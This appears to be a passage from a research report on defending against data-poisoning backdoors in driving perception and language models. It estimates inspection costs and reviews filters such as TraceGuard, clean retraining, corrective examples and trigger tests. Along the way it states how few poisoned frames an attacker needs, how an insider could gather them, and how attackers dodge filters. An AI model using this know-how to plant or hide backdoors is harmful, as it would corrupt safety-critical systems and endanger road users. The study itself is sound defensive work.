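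The experiments only partly show whether repeating poisoned examples works as well as adding different ones. Clarke and colleagues found that repeating poisoned lists worked nearly as well as adding different ones. But the 5,000 lists they repeated were already quite varied, so the comparison provides little evidence about a model that trains on three scenes. In *BadDreamer*, a few hundred insertions with overlapping windows were enough for a backdoor, but Shuai and colleagues did not run a comparison in which every poisoned window came from a different scene.

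Huang and colleagues used five poisoned robot recordings and left the same question open. They did not compare these with a larger number of shorter recordings, so a lack of variety may be one reason the arm rarely completed the attacker's task after ordinary training.

If near-identical frames each count in full, an insider could collect more than 250 poisoned frames of a roadside sticker in an afternoon, by driving past it four times while recording ten frames a second. If each pass counts only once, the same backdoor needs 250 passes, probably in many different places.

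## Finding and removing a few hundred poisoned frames among billions

Suppose a reviewer checks *m* frames drawn at random from a dataset of *N* frames, *k* of them poisoned. The chance of meeting at least one poisoned frame is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned frame, a reviewer has to check about 3*N*/*k* frames at random, where *N* is the number of frames in the dataset and *k* is the number poisoned. If 1% of the frames are poisoned, about 300 checks are enough in a dataset of any size. With 250 poisoned frames, the reviewer needs 12,000 checks in a dataset of a million frames and 12 million in a dataset of a billion. At five seconds a frame, 12 million checks take about 16,700 hours, or nine years of full-time work for one person.

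A large labelling firm could afford that, but finding one poisoned frame leaves 249 in place, and removing half of them by random inspection means looking at half the dataset. That figure for finding one is also right only if reviewers recognise every poisoned frame they see. If they notice only one in ten, they need 120 million checks. To catch the image-scaling attack on lane detectors, reviewers would have to look at the shrunken images the model trains on, because the full-size ones look normal.

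### Checking clips or sources

Poisoned frames often come in groups, so a developer might check whole clips or whole sources rather than single frames. The table is based on a hypothetical dataset of a billion frames in clips of 40, from 10,000 sources (such as cars or annotators) with 100,000 frames each. In this example, reviewers never draw the same frame, clip or source twice, which matters when only a few contain poison.

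| Unit checked | Where the 250 poisoned frames are | Checks for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame | Anywhere | 12 million frames |
| Clip | One in each of 250 clips | 300,000 clips |
| Clip | Packed into 7 clips | 8.7 million clips |
| Source | All from one source | 9,500 sources |

Checking clips helps most when the poisoned frames are scattered across many clips, provided the reviewer looks at every frame in each clip checked. An insider who mislabels seven whole clips is harder to find this way, but the backdoor may also be weaker because frames within a clip are nearly identical.

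Checking frames source by source reduces the total number of checks only if something already points to the bad source. Poisoned frames make up 0.25% of that source, so about 1,200 checks there would probably expose it. Without such a lead, making 1,200 checks on each of 10,000 sources again takes 12 million checks.

A good guess about the target helps as much. If the attack targets stop signs and one frame in 1,000 shows a stop sign, the reviewer can ignore the other frames and needs only 12,000 checks.

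### Filters when poison is rare

Software can score every frame, so it doesn't depend on a random sample happening to include a poisoned one. But many filters need enough poisoned examples to form a recognisable pattern. Activation clustering and spectral methods, for example, look for groups of poisoned examples in a network's internal features. Wu and colleagues tested both at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and judged them ineffective on all four of their datasets, including one of German traffic signs.

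Another type of filter relies on models fitting poisoned examples faster than clean ones, which gives the poisoned examples a lower loss early in training. Wu and colleagues used one to isolate the 500 most suspicious images in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. All 500 were poisoned when the attack had poisoned 10% of the dataset, but none were when it had poisoned 5%, or 2,500 images, because the gap in loss had become too small to separate the two groups.

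*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tries to widen that gap in rounds. Each round keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, trains the model to unlearn the other half, and sorts again, so the share of poison rises. If every round kept all 250 poisoned frames, a developer would need about 21 rounds to reduce a billion frames to a set that was half poison. Some clean examples also have losses as low as poisoned ones, and a billion frames would include a great many of them.

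Filters that look for isolated outliers can work better when poison is rare. In their work on CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that two such filters stayed fairly stable up to a poisoning rate of 5%. A third gave poisoned examples high scores at low rates, but at 10% it ranked every poisoned example below every clean one. When poison is common, poisoned examples are one another's nearest neighbours, so they no longer look isolated. Driving data could cause the same failure at a tiny poisoning rate, because 40 frames of one sticker in one street are already neighbours.

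### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of filtering. Its filter runs on image-text pairs before training. It uses existing image and text encoders to compute six features, such as whether similar images have similar captions and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its image better. It then ranks the examples by each feature and removes a group that ranks high on several.

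Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The outlier filter from Huang and colleagues removed only 7.4% of the poisoned examples in the same tests, far less than expected from their own results.

If TraceGuard did as well on driving data, it would remove 246 of 250 poisoned frames from a dataset of a billion, along with 54 million clean ones. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned frames to survive would have to insert about 15,600. The developer could probably do without the lost clean frames if they were ordinary ones.

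The filter was much less reliable at low poisoning rates. When Li and colleagues varied the rate of one attack, BadCLIP++, the filter missed every poisoned example at all four rates they tried below 5%, while discarding 10% of the data. Yet it caught all of them in the main test of the same attack, where the poisoning rate was about 0.3%, judging by the removal figures. Detection evidently depends on which clean examples surround the poison as well as the amount of poison, so the 98.4% figure may not carry over to a new dataset.

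An attack can also still work after a defense finds most of the poison. TraceGuard found 91% of the pairs poisoned by ToxicTextCLIP, the attack on captions, but removing just those pairs lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 79%. Removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%. The reported percentages fit a total of 900 poisoned pairs, which would leave 78 in the dataset. Yao and colleagues had found that 50 to 75 were enough for some versions of this attack in a much larger dataset, so the remaining 78 may have been enough here.

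An attacker who knows the filter can sometimes evade it. For an attack triggered by text, switching between two wordings cut the share of poison found from 100% to 13% without weakening the attack. But for BadCLIP++, changes that hid the poison also cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%.

False alarms matter more in driving data than the 5.4% average suggests. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison and 20% of a mixture from several sources. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a filter with formal guarantees, reports that imbalanced datasets make existing defences less accurate and increase their false positives. Fleet datasets are extremely imbalanced, and a filter is likely to flag the unusual scenes that developers work hardest to collect.

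Computing time is a smaller obstacle. TraceGuard took three to four hours to process its largest dataset, which had about 590,000 examples. At the same speed, a billion examples would take seven to nine months, which a large company could shorten by using more machines.

None of the 19 set-ups involved an object detector or driving data, and a frame with one altered box among 27 has no caption for a filter to compare. Filters may also fail when a developer reuses an existing network and trains only its last layer. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found that many clean examples then have losses as low as the poisoned ones. *AutoDetect* (2025) is one of the few filters designed for object detectors, specifically military ones.

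Most filters and other defences have also been developed for far higher poisoning rates than a few hundred frames in a billion. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) calls a rate of 1% "extremely low".

### What further clean training removes

A developer who can't find the poison can keep training on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues tried this on Pythia with the backdoor that switched its answers to German. They inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then continued with about 1,000 clean ones. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The backdoor still partly worked at the end.

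The clean batches also made the backdoor harder to notice. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. That soon stopped, while the real trigger kept working.

The defender did better in fine-tuning. When Llama trained on all the poisoned examples first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples there had been. But shuffling a dataset spreads the poison throughout it, so no long clean phase follows. A developer with a trusted set of frames would therefore do better to save some of them for the end of training than to mix them all in.

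Examples chosen to correct the behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models poisoned with 90 or 180 examples and trained them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples sharply reduced the attack's success rate, and 100 or more brought it below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero. The researchers caution that OpenAI's service probably changes relatively few of GPT-3.5's weights, which may have made the backdoor in that model easier to remove.

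These corrective examples didn't contain the trigger. They worked by discouraging German answers in general, which did no harm because the model didn't otherwise need to answer in German. A road-sign detector, however, has to keep reporting speed-limit signs, and every detector has to treat most of an image as background. A developer therefore can't suppress the attacker's chosen output everywhere, so the success with language models may not carry over.

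The results for detectors are worse. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% or 4% of the training set. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and a variant that looks for weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly. In most cases, the disappearance attack still hid over 40% of triggered signs. Compressing the test images also failed, because any compression strong enough to disable the backdoor badly damaged normal detection.

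That was a severe test, since the attackers controlled training and poisoned half the images. A backdoor planted with a few hundred frames might be easier to remove, but Wu and colleagues found a reason why fine-tuning can be less effective when fewer images are poisoned. Before fine-tuning, their model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 92% at a 10% rate. At the lower rate, the model therefore had little error to learn from, and fine-tuning changed its internal responses much less.

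### Corrective frames that show the trigger

By the gradient argument, ordinary clean frames are a slow remedy because they barely affect the trigger's weight, while clean counterexamples reduce it directly.

A developer can therefore add counterexamples on purpose, and needs few of them. If the only frames that show the trigger are 250 poisoned ones, adding 250 correctly labeled frames with the trigger reduces the attacker's share of the labels on such frames to half, and adding 2,250 reduces it to 10%, whatever the size of the dataset.

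The developer has to know the trigger or guess something close to it. Staff could photograph a few thousand signs with assorted stickers and label them correctly. This would probably weaken a backdoor triggered by a yellow note, but not one triggered by a person under an umbrella.

### Controls whose cost stays manageable

The figures in the next table follow from the inspection formula and the same imagined dataset of a billion frames, not from experiments.

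| Control | How its cost grows with the dataset | What it takes against 250 poisoned frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance records | A little storage per frame | About 1,200 checks, once suspicion falls on one source |
| Limit on each source | Little computing, but more sources needed | Over 4 million sources, each supplying fewer than 250 frames |
| Label cross-checks | Computing per frame, human review per disagreement | Depends on the number of innocent disagreements |
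| Tests with candidate triggers | Not at all | About 20 test images per trigger |

Provenance records list the car, time, place, annotator and labelling software behind each frame. They are cheap to keep, and once a developer finds one poisoned frame, they can be used to pull every other frame from the same origin. They don't reveal the poisoning on their own, however, and frames poisoned by an insider can have accurate records. The place is the useful entry for tracing a sticker filmed by many honest drivers, and the software version is the useful one if a backdoored labelling model produced the labels.

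Limiting each source's share of the dataset works better if a backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the frames than if it needs a fixed number. In a billion frames, a 0.1% limit allows one source a million, which is 4,000 times the 250 an attacker needs under the count rule. A limit of fewer than 250 frames per source would work against an attacker who controls only one source. Tesla has enough cars to make that limit conceivable for recordings, but applying it to labels would take about 4 million annotators, which no company has. The limit could apply only to labels for critical objects such as stop signs, which would require about 4,000 annotators if those signs appear in one frame in 1,000. An attacker with several accounts could still get around it.

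In a label cross-check, a second model or annotator labels the same frame, and people review the disagreements. This targets the wrong labels that most attacks need. The TraceGuard experiments included a filter of this kind, VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for mismatches between image and text. It caught 98% of the poison in the simple patch attack, but also removed 31% of the clean data. It caught none of the poison in MP-Nav, an attack whose images and text match plausibly.

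Reviewers would have fewer frames to check if they looked only for dangerous mistakes. If the second model reads a stop sign where the label says "speed limit" in one clean frame in a million, reviewers would need a day or two to check about 1,000 clean frames and the 250 poisoned ones. For disappearance attacks, a laser scan can reveal a solid object with no box around it. Cross-checks still miss patches on walls because every label in those frames is correct, and a second model trained on the same data may have the same backdoor.

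Testers can check the finished model for a backdoor by putting candidate triggers, such as stickers and cones, into held-out scenes and looking for errors. If a backdoor works half the time, the chance that it fails on all 20 of 20 suitable images is about one in a million. Testing 10,000 candidate triggers at 20 images each would take 200,000 images, whatever the size of the training set.

However, the attacker can choose from a much longer list of triggers. A thousand everyday objects make almost 500,000 pairs, before counting their colours and positions. Testing objects similar to the trigger can help reveal a backdoor, as when a blue rider partly activated one meant for a yellow rider, but the Pythia results suggest that further clean training removes many of these partial responses.

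Software can also search for triggers by working backwards from the model's errors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that classifier defences assume each image has one label, an assumption that doesn't hold for detectors. The paper also describes ODSCAN, which adapts the search to detectors by narrowing the range of possible triggers.

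Studies disagree on whether a low poisoning rate also hides the backdoor from tests of the finished model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that such tests generally detect more backdoors at higher poisoning rates. *HalluProbe* (2026), which tests vision-language models, reports consistently high detection once there is enough poison for the attack to work. The second pattern would be much better for the safety of large datasets, because a backdoor strong enough to be dangerous would also be detectable.

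A last option is to check inputs while the model is in use. One such defence, in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), caught 97% of triggered inputs when 1% of the training data was poisoned. At 0.1% the attack itself failed, so the experiment didn't test the defence against a backdoor that works at such a low rate. *ODPure* (2026) is designed to neutralise triggers in a detector's input without access to the detector's training data. The computation it needs therefore doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but a car would have to run it on every frame, fast enough to brake in time.
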